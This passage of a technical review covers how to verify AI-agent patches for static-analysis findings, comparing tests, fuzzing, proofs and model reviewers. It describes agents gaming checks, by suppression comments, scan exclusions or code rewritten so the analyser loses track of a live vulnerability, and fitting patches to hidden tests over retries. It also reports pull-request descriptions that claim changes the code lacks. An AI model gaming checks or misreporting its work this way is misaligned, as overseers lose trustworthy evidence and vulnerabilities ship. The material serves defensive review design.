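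An agent can silence the analyser by adding a suppression comment or excluding a file from the scan. A keyword search finds the comment, and scanning with the main branch's settings undoes the exclusion. It is harder to detect a patch that rewrites the code so that the analyser can no longer trace untrusted data through it. The vulnerability is still there, but the analyser no longer reports it, and the settings are unchanged. Somebody has to run the attack against the patched code to distinguish such a patch from a real repair.

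### Stronger evidence for the payment patch

The payment program shows what further evidence can add. Suppose a payment to an unknown account should fail. One patch wrongly skips such payments, while the other correctly raises `UnknownAccount`.

| Evidence | Wrong patch (skips the payment) | Correct patch (raises `UnknownAccount`) |
|---|---|---|
| Build and rescan | Passes | Passes |
| Existing tests, which use only real accounts | Passes | Passes |
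| New test that pays an unknown account and expects `UnknownAccount` | Fails | Passes |
| Comparison with the old program | Differs: no error | Differs: another error |
| Fuzzing for crashes | Finds nothing | May report the new error as a crash |
| Proof that the program never uses `null` as an account | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Proof that every completed payment reaches its account | Fails | Succeeds |

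More expensive evidence isn't always better. Fuzzing favours the wrong patch here, and the first of the two proofs can't tell the patches apart.

### A test that fails before the patch and passes after it

A new test is much more informative if it fails on the old code. The failure shows that the test can detect the problem, and passing after the patch shows that the patch removed it, at least for that input. SWE-bench uses such tests together with regression tests that pass both before and after the fix. For OpenTripPlanner, a test could supply a zip bomb that the old program unpacks and the new one must refuse. The test would then fail if the agent raised the limit enough to let the zip bomb through.

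Someone other than the repair agent should write the test, so that any misunderstanding the agent has is not built into it. The zip bomb could come from a security specialist or from a separate agent that sees the finding but not the patch. For many findings, no such test exists. An unused field, for example, doesn't affect what the program does, so the rescan is the only check that can fail before the patch and pass after it.

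A pipeline can also check whether the tests depend on the repair. Republic World gives the example of a shop where a manager must approve refunds above $500. If someone deletes the approval check from the code, a test should fail. A pipeline can likewise delete the condition that a patch adds and rerun the tests. If every test still passes, the tests provide no evidence about the repair. This takes one extra test run and doesn't need an official fix, which a company with a new finding doesn't have. SWE-ABS needs an official fix for each task and cost $4.98 for each task it strengthened.

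### Tests that the agent cannot see or edit

Hidden tests prevent an agent from fitting its patch to particular inputs. A company can keep them in a separate repository and run them after the agent has finished. If the pipeline returns the failure messages to the agent, the agent can fit its patch to the hidden tests too after enough rounds. When a patch fails a hidden test, it is safer to send it to a person than back to the agent.

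Tests in a public repository may not be hidden from an agent that has no access to the repository, because the model may have memorized them. OpenAI found that every model it examined could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's official fixes or task descriptions from memory. Memorization is less of a concern for a company's private code.

Whoever writes a hidden test must also avoid the `get_annotation` mistake by checking only behaviour that the agent could have inferred from the finding and the code. This takes time, and the tests need maintenance like any others. They make the most sense for code such as payments and permissions, where the same tests will be used to check many patches over the years.

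Showing the agent more tests takes less effort but is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the tests the agent could see, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for the database program but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

### Comparing the old and new programs

Most static-analysis findings concern maintainability, and their patches should usually leave the program's behaviour unchanged. A pipeline can check this by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, such as recorded customer requests, and comparing their results, errors and database changes. Nobody has to write down the expected results, because they come from the old version. With suitable inputs, the comparison would reveal the missing Gerrit number, the changed line endings and the record that `expensive()` no longer saves.

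Both payment patches differ from the old program, and a person has to decide which difference is acceptable, because the comparison only detects differences and doesn't identify mistakes. The pipeline also has to ignore values that change on every run, such as times and random identifiers, and replace outside services so that the test doesn't charge a customer twice.

A program known to be correct can also serve as a reference. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their labels, they asked whether each patch behaved like the official fix. Of the thirty patches that had passed both the original tests and SWE-ABS's stronger ones, three were wrong because each failed to handle an input that the official fix handled and no test used. The sample is small, and because the researchers checked the language models' initial judgements, the result does not measure how well an automatic comparison would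 do.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing generates inputs that nobody thought of, so it is useful for code that reads files or network data. But basic fuzzing misses wrong results, such as the accented letters lost in Shafique and colleagues' file-transfer program.

Combining fuzzing with comparison removes part of this weakness. The fuzzer generates the inputs, and any difference between the old and new programs should be investigated. This is easy to set up for a function that takes a string and returns a number. For a function that needs a database and a logged-in user, someone must first build that environment, and the fuzzer may need hours to reach the changed lines. A company could fuzz its file parsers every night and use ordinary tests for most other code.

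### Machine-checked proof

A test covers one input, while a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Li and colleagues' results with EVIDENT give some idea of how often such a proof is practical. EVIDENT ruled out the reported error for 102 of the 160 false positives but could not do so for the other 58, although that code was also safe. They ran it on findings, not patches, but a company could analyse the repaired code to check that the error can no longer happen.

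A proof is only as good as its specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. EVIDENT's specification is that a certain memory or integer error never occurs. The payment patch that loses money would satisfy a similar specification, because it never uses `null` as an account. To reject that patch, the specification has to describe the payment itself:

*If* `pay(id, amount)` *finishes without an error, then the balance of account* `id` *is higher by* `amount` *than before.*

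The patch that skips unknown accounts breaks this rule because it changes no balance and still finishes without an error. The patch that raises `UnknownAccount` satisfies it.

In the program that replays old records, though, skipping closed accounts is the right behaviour. The same specification would reject the correct patch there and accept the wrong one, and the proof would be valid in both cases. A language model can draft a specification, but somebody who knows what the program is for has to read it, which is usually less work than reading all the code it covers.

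## Using a second model to screen patches

A company can also have a second language model review each patch. The model can catch mistakes that nobody thought to test for. For example, by comparing the patch with the finding and the surrounding code, it might detect that a payment to an unknown account now disappears without an error. A review costs a few cents, but the company needs to know how often the model accepts wrong patches and rejects correct ones.

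Before a repair, a second model can filter out findings that the agent will probably fail to fix. After the repair, it can reject patches before a person spends time on them. Google has tested both uses, and Meta's repair agent also uses a model as a judge.

### Google's two filters

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, added both filters to Passerine, Google's internal repair agent. The first filter, abstention, uses only the bug report:

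1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, reads the report's title and description, a list of the agent's tools and its limit of 25 steps. It does not see the code.
2. The prompt includes five guidelines for recognising a bug the agent can fix. For example, the report should point to the exact place in the code, and the fix should be small and local.
3. The model answers "success" or "failure". The system looks up the probability that the model gave to "success" and starts the repair only if it is at least 50%.

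The second filter, validation, examines each patch:

1. The system builds the code and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. If the bug report came with a test that reproduces the bug, the system runs that test instead. It also drops any attempt in which the agent's own last test run failed.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original versions of the files that the agent edited. It then writes a "fix specification", which lists what a correct fix should do.
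3. In a second call, the model reads the report, the specification, the patch and the agent's test results. It decides whether the patch fixes the bug and explains why.
4. The system computes a confidence score for each accepted patch from the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. A company can show developers every accepted patch or only those with the highest scores.

Cambronero and colleagues tested the filters on 174 human-reported bugs. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug, and an attempt counted as a success if it passed a hidden test. They also tested validation alone on two sets of machine-reported bugs: 198 Java crashes caused by `null` and 50 bugs reported by sanitizers, tools that detect errors such as invalid memory access while a program runs.

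### The gains and the good patches lost

Without filters, 11% of the attempts on the human-reported bugs succeeded. Abstention cut the 174 bugs to 39 and raised the success rate to 21%. The build and test checks alone raised it to 14%. The effect of adding the model's review depended on how strictly the system used it:

| Patches that validation accepts | Success rate, validation only | Success rate, both filters | Bugs left with both filters | Good patches that validation keeps |
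|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patch the model judges correct | 16% | 29% | 33 | 54% |
| Top quarter by score | 21% | 35% | 25 | 36% |
| Top tenth by score | 29% | 53% | 12 | 16% |

The strictest setting makes a patch about five times as likely to be good, but leaves developers with far fewer good patches. If the agent makes its 20 attempts and the system shows a developer one surviving patch per bug, about 20 of the 174 patches would be good without filters. With both filters at their strictest, about 6 of 12 would be good. Developers would see roughly 150 fewer bad patches, some of which the build would have stopped anyway, and would lose about two thirds of the good ones.

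Most of that loss comes from abstention. The agent fixed 47 of the bugs in at least one attempt, and the published rates imply that abstention excluded 30 of them. On average, the agent had fixed those 30 in about 40% of attempts.

Abstention may also work poorly on static analysis findings. The abstention step tended to accept longer bug reports that named more code, but an analyser's findings are all similar in form. Cambronero and colleagues did not test it on machine-reported bugs, which they assumed were suitable for repair. A company could instead decline findings from analyser rules on which its agent has a poor record.

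Validation did help with the machine-reported crashes, which are closer to static-analysis findings. At the strictest setting, it raised the success rate from 38% to 62%. For the sanitizer bugs, the rate rose from 50% to 62%, but showing a developer four patches that had passed the reproduction test worked better and gave a 74% chance that at least one was good.

A specification written by a model can contain the same mistake as the patch it is used to check. One bug report asked for a number to appear without decimals in certain cases, but the agent removed the decimals everywhere. The model's specification had also missed this distinction, so the wrong patch passed.

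### Three Claude models as reviewers

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested model reviewers on the 90 agent-written Django patches described earlier. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but under the corrected labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

The reviewers were Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, running in Claude Code. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewer worked in a container whose only internet access was the connection to the model. It received the bug report and the repository with the patch applied, and it could run commands and write its own tests. It could not see the official fix, the scoring tests or the messages of the agent that wrote the patch. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for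 an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
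| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

High effort lowered the false success rate of every model, but every model still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. Google's validation model did about as badly. Among patches that had passed the build and tests, it accepted 42% of the wrong ones when the system used only its yes-or-no verdict, and it rejected 24% of the good ones.

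Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. Raising its effort from low to medium caught 11 more wrong patches at about $0.41 each, while raising it from medium to high caught one more for $2.30. The smaller models, however, improved considerably at high effort.

The low false alarm rate at low effort is partly luck. Opus skipped its thinking step in 18 of those reviews and accepted the patch every time, and 12 of those patches happened to be correct.

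Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their feedback. A pipeline that keeps only the verdict discards this information, so pipelines should also pass the feedback to the human reviewer.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

Shen and colleagues preregistered only the Opus part, publicly filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main reviews. Its results support the claims that Opus accepts fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, and that medium effort is at most 15 percentage points worse than high. They chose the hypotheses for Sonnet and Haiku after seeing the data, so those results are exploratory.

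The labels are a more serious problem, because 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong are the disputed ones described earlier, whose bug reports may not require the tested behaviour. Without those patches, no model shows a reliable benefit from high effort. If all 32 count as correct, Opus at medium effort accepts 9 of 23 wrong patches (39%) and rejects 17 of 67 correct ones (25%). Its false success rate is somewhat lower than under the original labels, but its false alarm rate is about four times as high, so Opus still does not screen patches well.

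Opus 5.5 judged which patches belonged among the 32, and no person checked its judgements. Model agents also applied the rules for correcting the labels, although each of the three researchers checked 30 of the patches. Models classified the reviewers' reasons, including the 111 cases in which the reviewer described the defect. The lead author, Zax Shen, develops Trust My Bot, which uses a model to review code before it is pushed. He therefore has a commercial interest in such gates, although the results do little to promote them.

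Finally, Opus had memorized many of the official fixes. Given only the bug report, it reproduced every line the researchers scored for 38 of 67 issues. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully reproduced, compared with 27% for issues whose fix it reproduced only in part. It may have accepted wrong patches because they resembled a memorized fix, or the issues in the first group may be harder to review. The error rates may be quite different on a company's private code.

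### The gate as a calculation

The measured rates for Opus can now replace the invented ones in the earlier example of 100 patches. Let *w* be the share of incoming patches that are wrong, *s* the false success rate and *a* the false alarm rate. Then

share of accepted patches that are wrong = *w* × *s* / (*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *a*))

Shen and colleagues report that SWE-ABS's stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. The table applies the rates for Opus at medium effort (26 of 55 and 2 of 35) to 1,000 patches, first assuming that 16.7% of them are wrong and then that half are.

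| Per 1,000 patches | 16.7% arrive wrong | 50% arrive wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted | 79 | 236 |
| Wrong patches rejected | 88 | 264 |
| Correct patches accepted | 785 | 471 |
| Correct patches rejected | 48 | 29 |
| Share of accepted patches still wrong | 9.1% | 33.4% |

In the first case, the gate cuts the share of wrong patches from 16.7% to 9.1%. The model's fee, about $95 for 1,000 reviews, hardly matters. The bigger drawback is losing correct patches. The gate prevents 88 wrong acceptances but rejects 48 correct patches, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong patch does more than about half as much harm as losing a correct one.

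In the second case, a third of the patches that the same reviewer accepts are wrong, so when a company gives its agent harder findings, it should re-estimate the share of incoming patches that are wrong.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer sees each patch once. If the pipeline returns rejected patches to the agent for another attempt, the agent has several chances to get a wrong patch accepted. With a false success rate of 47% and independent verdicts, the reviewer would accept at least one of three wrong patches about 85% of the time. The agent also reads the reviewer's objections and can write its next patch to answer them. A company should include these retries when it measures how well the screening works.

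### Reviewers that see the author's reasoning

A coding agent reviews its own patch less reliably in the session where it wrote the patch than in a fresh one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate them for correctness. In a fresh session, the models about 99% of the time rated a patch that passed the tests above one that failed them. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

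The models mostly became too lenient towards wrong patches. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch did not have this effect, and more reasoning did not reliably remove it. The 99% figure is not comparable with Shen and colleagues' results, because their study used only patches that had already passed the original tests, and correct and wrong patches are harder to tell apart in that group.

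Google's experiment also suggests that showing a validation model the agent's reasoning can make it accept more wrong patches. A version that read the full record of the agent's work, including its reasoning, accepted 93% of the wrong patches that had passed the build and tests, compared with 42% for the standard version. It also worked without a fix specification, which may explain part of the difference. On sanitizer bugs, the version with the full record did slightly better at the strictest setting, so seeing the agent's reasoning isn't always harmful.

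GitLab advises companies to use a separate model for review, or at least a separate session without access to the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch. A new session is easy to set up. The pipeline can give it the finding, the code, the patch and the test results, but leave out that agent's argument that the patch is correct.

### Mistakes that models share

A reviewer in a new session doesn't see the reasoning behind the patch, but if it is built on the same model that wrote the patch, it still has the same training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and factual questions, though not on code. Checking helped most when the solver and the checker came from different model families, and least when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

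When a model reviews code, its ability can matter more than its model family. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
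|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs but made the stronger writer's programs worse, often by replacing a working solution. A repair pipeline can avoid this by letting the reviewer accept or reject a patch but not rewrite it. The contest problems were self-contained, while a repair has to fit into a large codebase.

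Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, and one review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A small model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song could not fully verify the records of the Claude reviews, and only ten of the 30 items were code, so this is weak evidence about patches.

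A model may also appear to favour its own code because it prefers the code's style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but other models judging the same pairs also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the remaining preference was for documented code, and it was no longer significant after the researchers rewrote the code in a uniform style.

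Changing the model family does not make errors independent. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five reviewing models largely found the same bugs, and in 19 of 150 code samples none of them found anything. Shen and colleagues' data show the same pattern within one family. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors were independent, they would both have accepted about 13 of the wrong patches, but they both accepted 21. Some of those 21 may have disputed labels, so accepting them could have been reasonable.

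A panel of reviewers therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation *r*, they are worth roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. The task was classifying text rather than reviewing code. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, or about 3.5 votes by the same formula.

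Models are most likely to share a mistake when the code depends on a rule that nobody has given them. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs that broke industry-specific conventions and had four AI reviewers from three model families examine each bug five times. No reviewer ever detected that one program accepted a type of medical code as a main diagnosis when coding rules do not allow it. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped values were the official ones.

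Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, though Zietsman wrote them knowing what the bugs were. The experiment is small, but a model reviewing the payment patch would face the same problem, whichever model family it belonged to.

### When a model may filter and when it may approve

A company can reasonably use a model to filter patches before people see them, because it can limit the harm from the model's mistakes. If the model declines a finding or rejects a patch, the finding should stay open so that a developer can still fix it. A person can also inspect a sample of the rejected patches to estimate how many were good.

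A rejection is also easier to check than an approval. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch or gave no usable verdict included an input with its result, or a command that the reviewer had run. A pipeline can require every rejection to include one of these, then rerun it. If the failure is real, a person still has to decide whether it matters, because most of the false alarms described real defects that the official fix also had. An approval can't be checked in the same way, because the reviewer may not have tried an input that would expose a defect.

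Letting a model approve patches without a person is reasonable only where a wrong merge does little harm. For the gate that leaves 9.1% of accepted patches wrong, a one-hour human review that catches half of the wrong ones would be worth doing, by the earlier formula, if the harm from a wrong merge is equivalent to more than about 22 hours of work. The threshold falls to about 6 hours if half of the incoming patches are wrong.

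For an unused private field, the model's approval can be enough once the build, scan and text search have passed. For a published library or payment code, the model can reject a patch or add comments for the reviewer, but its approval should not replace any of the required evidence.

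## Explaining the patch to its reviewer

Reviewers usually get a written explanation with an agent's patch. The explanation can show them where to look, but it can also make a wrong patch seem correct.

### What an explanation can cover

An explanation can cover why the finding matters, what the patch changes and why that fixes the problem, and which checks the patch has passed and what remains uncertain. A reviewer has to verify each of these in a different way, as the payment program shows:

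| Subject | Example | How a reviewer can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the finding matters | "`find` returns `null` for an unknown account, so the next line can fail." | Read `find`, or run the program with an unknown account |
| What the patch changes | "`pay` now raises `UnknownAccount`." | Read the patch |
| Why that fixes the problem | "`credit` never runs without an account." | Trace every path to `credit`, or run a test |
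| Which checks the patch has passed | "The build, the rescan and all tests pass." | Open the CI record, or repeat the checks |
| What remains uncertain | "No test uses a closed account." | Search the tests, although this can't show that the list of gaps is complete |

The reviewer can't tell from the code whether a payment to an unknown account should fail, and needs a document or a person who knows. Claims about why the agent chose a particular fix are even harder to verify, but the reviewer can ignore them because they don't affect whether the patch is correct.

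*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) separates causal clarity (why a failure happened) from actionability (what to inspect or change). An explanation can have one without the other. For example, "Check `a` before using it" is actionable, but it doesn't explain to the reviewer how `a` could be `null`.

When describing its checks, the agent should also say whether each assertion was set before the patch existed or revised to fit it, because "the new test passes" could describe either case. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that these are different kinds of evidence.

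### What developers asked for in 2021

*Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed software practitioners about automatically generated patches and analysed 103 responses. The table combines answers to several questions about what would raise practitioners' trust in a patch or help them validate it.

| Evidence | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Additional test cases | 93% |
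| The locations of the fault and the fix | 85% |
| Test cases that the repair tool generated | 79% |
| Code coverage of the tests used | 76% |
| Share of possible inputs tested | 71% |
| Logical constraints | 70% |
| Assertions in the program | 68% |

Logical constraints and assertions are small specifications, such as a rule that an array index must be smaller than the array's length. Developers preferred tests, perhaps because they write and read them every day.

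In answer to open questions, only between 8 and 10 of the 103 participants mentioned an explanation of the patch, the root cause or the fix. But people tick a suggested item far more readily than they think of one themselves, so these counts can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

Noller and colleagues ran this survey in June 2021, before current agents existed. It recorded what developers thought would help them review patches, and no participant reviewed a patch as part of it. Mirchev and colleagues nevertheless cite it as having found that explanations help developers do so. A model can now write an explanation for every patch at almost no cost, and newer experiments have tested whether such explanations improve people's judgement.

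### How the Sonar agent presents its patches

Mirchev and colleagues give each hunk its own explanation of how it helped to resolve particular findings. They decided against a single explanation for the whole run because a failed quality gate can involve many unrelated findings.

Each inline suggestion on the original pull request shows a finding, the proposed edit, its location and the explanation. The developer selects the fixes they want and commits them together. The agent can instead open a separate pull request that lists the findings it fixed, with their severity, a short summary and a link to the analysis. In one example, the agent fixed 26 findings this way. Developers can add their own changes before merging the separate pull request, or copy individual commits to another branch. This option suits larger batches, while inline suggestions keep a small fix next to the code under discussion.

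Both forms group the edits by finding. Mirchev and colleagues chose this layout after trying others, because it lets a developer think about one problem at a time even when the fix touches several places. They also found that more than ten findings could overwhelm a developer, so the initial view is minimal and hides the detailed explanations until the developer opens them.

Hiding detail makes sense, but the reviewer should see any doubt about the patch without clicking. Mirchev and colleagues don't mention telling the reviewer what remains untested, and they don't report how often developers open the explanations.

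Grouping by finding causes confusion when two fixes share a hunk. Suppose SonarQube reports a repeated text string and an unexplained number in the same file. The agent fixes both by defining constants at the top:

```java
// Both suggestions show this whole hunk:
private static final String JSON = "application/json";  // for the repeated string
private static final int TIMEOUT_SECONDS = 30;          // for the unexplained number
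```

The developer sees the same lines in both suggestions and may not know that the software applies the hunk only once if they accept both. A developer who accepts only one suggestion would presumably get both constants, one unused. The explanation could prevent some of this confusion by naming the other finding that needs the same hunk.

### An experiment on trust and agreement

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested how the amount of explanation affects reviewers. They had 34 people with programming experience decide whether to accept nine real changes to a collection of Python algorithms. Each change was under 55 lines long and came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to accept or reject it. Every participant saw three changes at each level of explanation:

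| What the participant saw | Mean trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI | Mean time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 s |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 s |
| The same, plus explanations attached to highlighted code | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 s |

Full explanations earned the most trust, but participants followed the AI most often when they saw only its reasons. After correction for multiple comparisons, full explanations earned significantly more trust than the bare recommendation, and reasons alone produced significantly more agreement than the bare recommendation. No other differences were significant, so those between full explanations and reasons alone could be due to chance. A programming mistake also paired some changes with certain levels of explanation more often than with others, so part of the effect may come from the changes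 themselves.

Gao and colleagues used only AI recommendations that matched the project's own decisions, so their experiment can't show whether explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong. They acknowledge this limit and propose a follow-up that includes flawed recommendations.

They also suggest that participants may have agreed with the AI less often when given full explanations because their trust was better calibrated. Their data don't support this, because whenever participants disagreed with the AI, they also disagreed with the project's decision. One participant accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, because the AI's argument seemed to contradict its conclusion. The participant had read carefully, but the project had also rejected the change.

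A vendor could easily misuse this result by choosing the explanation format that gets the most patches accepted, which may also be the one that gets the most wrong patches accepted.

### When the AI's output is wrong

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, did include wrong output, though they tested assertions instead of patches. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion about its result that an OpenAI model had written. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident in both cases.

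Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain language, but overall the comments did not improve accuracy. People judged assertions less accurately with poor comments than with good ones, and poor comments made them more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

One function in the study returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` it correctly returns `[1]`, but the incorrect assertion checks for `[1, 1]`. An accurate comment on that assertion would describe the wrong rule, and the reader would still have to notice the error. The reader can spot it much faster from the two lists and their result. An accurate description of a patch has the same limit, so an explanation should include at least one input with its result before and after the change.

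### Explanations that don't match the patch

The Sonar agent explains its patches after finishing them, so the stated reason may not be the one that produced the patch. For a reviewer, it matters more that the explanation accurately describes the code and the problem.

The explanations that AI repair systems give for their patches are often incorrect. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, had annotators check 1,756 explanations from three research systems against the bug and the developers' own fix. The annotators judged 69.3% incorrect. Two of the systems used CodeLlama 13B, a small model from 2023. The third, ReInFix, used GPT-4o, and 57.1% of its explanations were incorrect. The sample wasn't limited to patches that had passed their tests, so the error rate among patches that reach a reviewer is probably lower.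 Newer models may also do better.

Even an incorrect explanation can be useful if a reviewer checks it. For example, a method in the Java library Jackson returned a string without checking whether it was `null`. ReInFix found and added the missing check. Another system, ThinkRepair, produced an explanation that wrongly identified returning the string as the mistake. Its patch passed every available test but was wrong, and a reviewer could have caught the error by comparing the explanation with the code.

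A patch can also pass its tests when the model has misunderstood the bug. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, tested three models, including GPT-5, on 832 Java bugs. Besides writing a patch, the models had to identify the tests that exposed the bug, predict which lines those tests would execute, or write new tests. They named exactly the right tests for only 23.0% to 40.9% of the bugs. Successful repairs generally came with better answers, but some passing patches came with wrong ones.

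Cai and colleagues also examined 812 repairs by hand and found what they call repair hallucinations in 72.7% of them. The term includes patches that don't compile or that fail the developers' tests, so the figure is closer to a failure rate than to a measure of invented claims. In 45.9% of the repairs with hallucinations, the model had located the wrong cause. "Why that fixes the problem" is therefore the part of an explanation that most needs checking.

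The models in this study had to predict which tests would fail and which lines would run, but a pipeline can measure both. The pipeline should insert those facts into the explanation from its own records and have the model write only what the records don't contain.

### Pull-request descriptions and their code

Agents also describe their changes in the text of a pull request. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared these descriptions with the code changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406 of them (1.7%). The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, and was 2.1% for bug fixes.

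The true rate is probably higher, because the formula used to detect mismatches missed about 45% of the clear ones that human judges found in 600 pull requests. The formula considers the description's length, the types of file it mentions and the kind of task, so it would also have trouble detecting a description that names the right files but misstates what their code does.

In a manual classification of 432 full or partial mismatches, the most common type, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the code did not contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. An omission is harder for a reviewer to notice because nothing in the description directs them to the omitted change.

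Maintainers accepted only 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, so it may not show that reviewers catch misleading descriptions. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and maintainers accepted just 3.4% of those. Some may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Their figures imply that maintainers accepted most of the other agents' mismatched pull requests, about 62%, compared with about 82% of those agents' other pull requests.

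*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, reporting that agents' descriptions consistently have high semantic similarity to their changes. Semantic similarity mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "Rejects payments to unknown accounts" and "skips payments to unknown accounts" are very similar by that measure, but a reviewer of the payment program needs to know which one the patch does.

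Accurate descriptions of individual hunks can also fail to describe the whole patch accurately. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises companies that build agents to have the agent describe the change as a whole rather than assemble a description from individual commit messages. The Sonar agent's explanations of each hunk could similarly miss a problem caused by two edits that are harmless on their own.

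### Checking an explanation with tools

A reviewer can't check every sentence by hand, so researchers have tried to automate some of the work. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, did this with a logic-based analyser:

1. A model answers a question about the code in ordinary language.
2. A model converts that answer into formal facts, such as "this line assigns a value to `x`".
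3. The analyser applies fixed logical rules to the facts and determines whether the model's conclusion follows.

The method validated 13 of the explanations for 20 errors in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. It also caught 6 of the model's 8 wrong answers on 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent.

However, the method doesn't check whether the facts are true of the code. One of their own examples shows why this matters:

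```c
for (unsigned i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)
```

Gemini's output sometimes included the claim that `i < len` makes it safe to read `str[i]`. But the program reads `str[i]` before it checks the length, so a large enough `start` makes it read past the end of the text. If the facts supplied by the model wrongly put the length check first, the analyser will validly derive a false conclusion. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a conventional code analyser could supply the facts instead, but they leave this to future work. Until then, a reviewer has to compare the facts with the code, which is easier than checking a page of argument.

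An explanation can also include tests that the pipeline can run. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a system whose explanations can serve as property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs. For the payment program, the rule might be that a payment to any number without an account raises an error. These tests rejected 105 of 245 wrong patches and 19 of 151 correct ones (13%). The other 57% of wrong patches passed, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a patch is correct. The test still has an advantage over prose because the reviewer can read its rule, decide whether the rule is the right one and run the test again.

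Nguyen Tung and colleagues built MetaReJ, a detector that looks for contradictions instead. It creates several versions of the faulty program, some of which keep the original bug and some of which change it. The model explains how to fix each version and then judges whether that explanation also applies to the original program. If its answers are inconsistent, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect.

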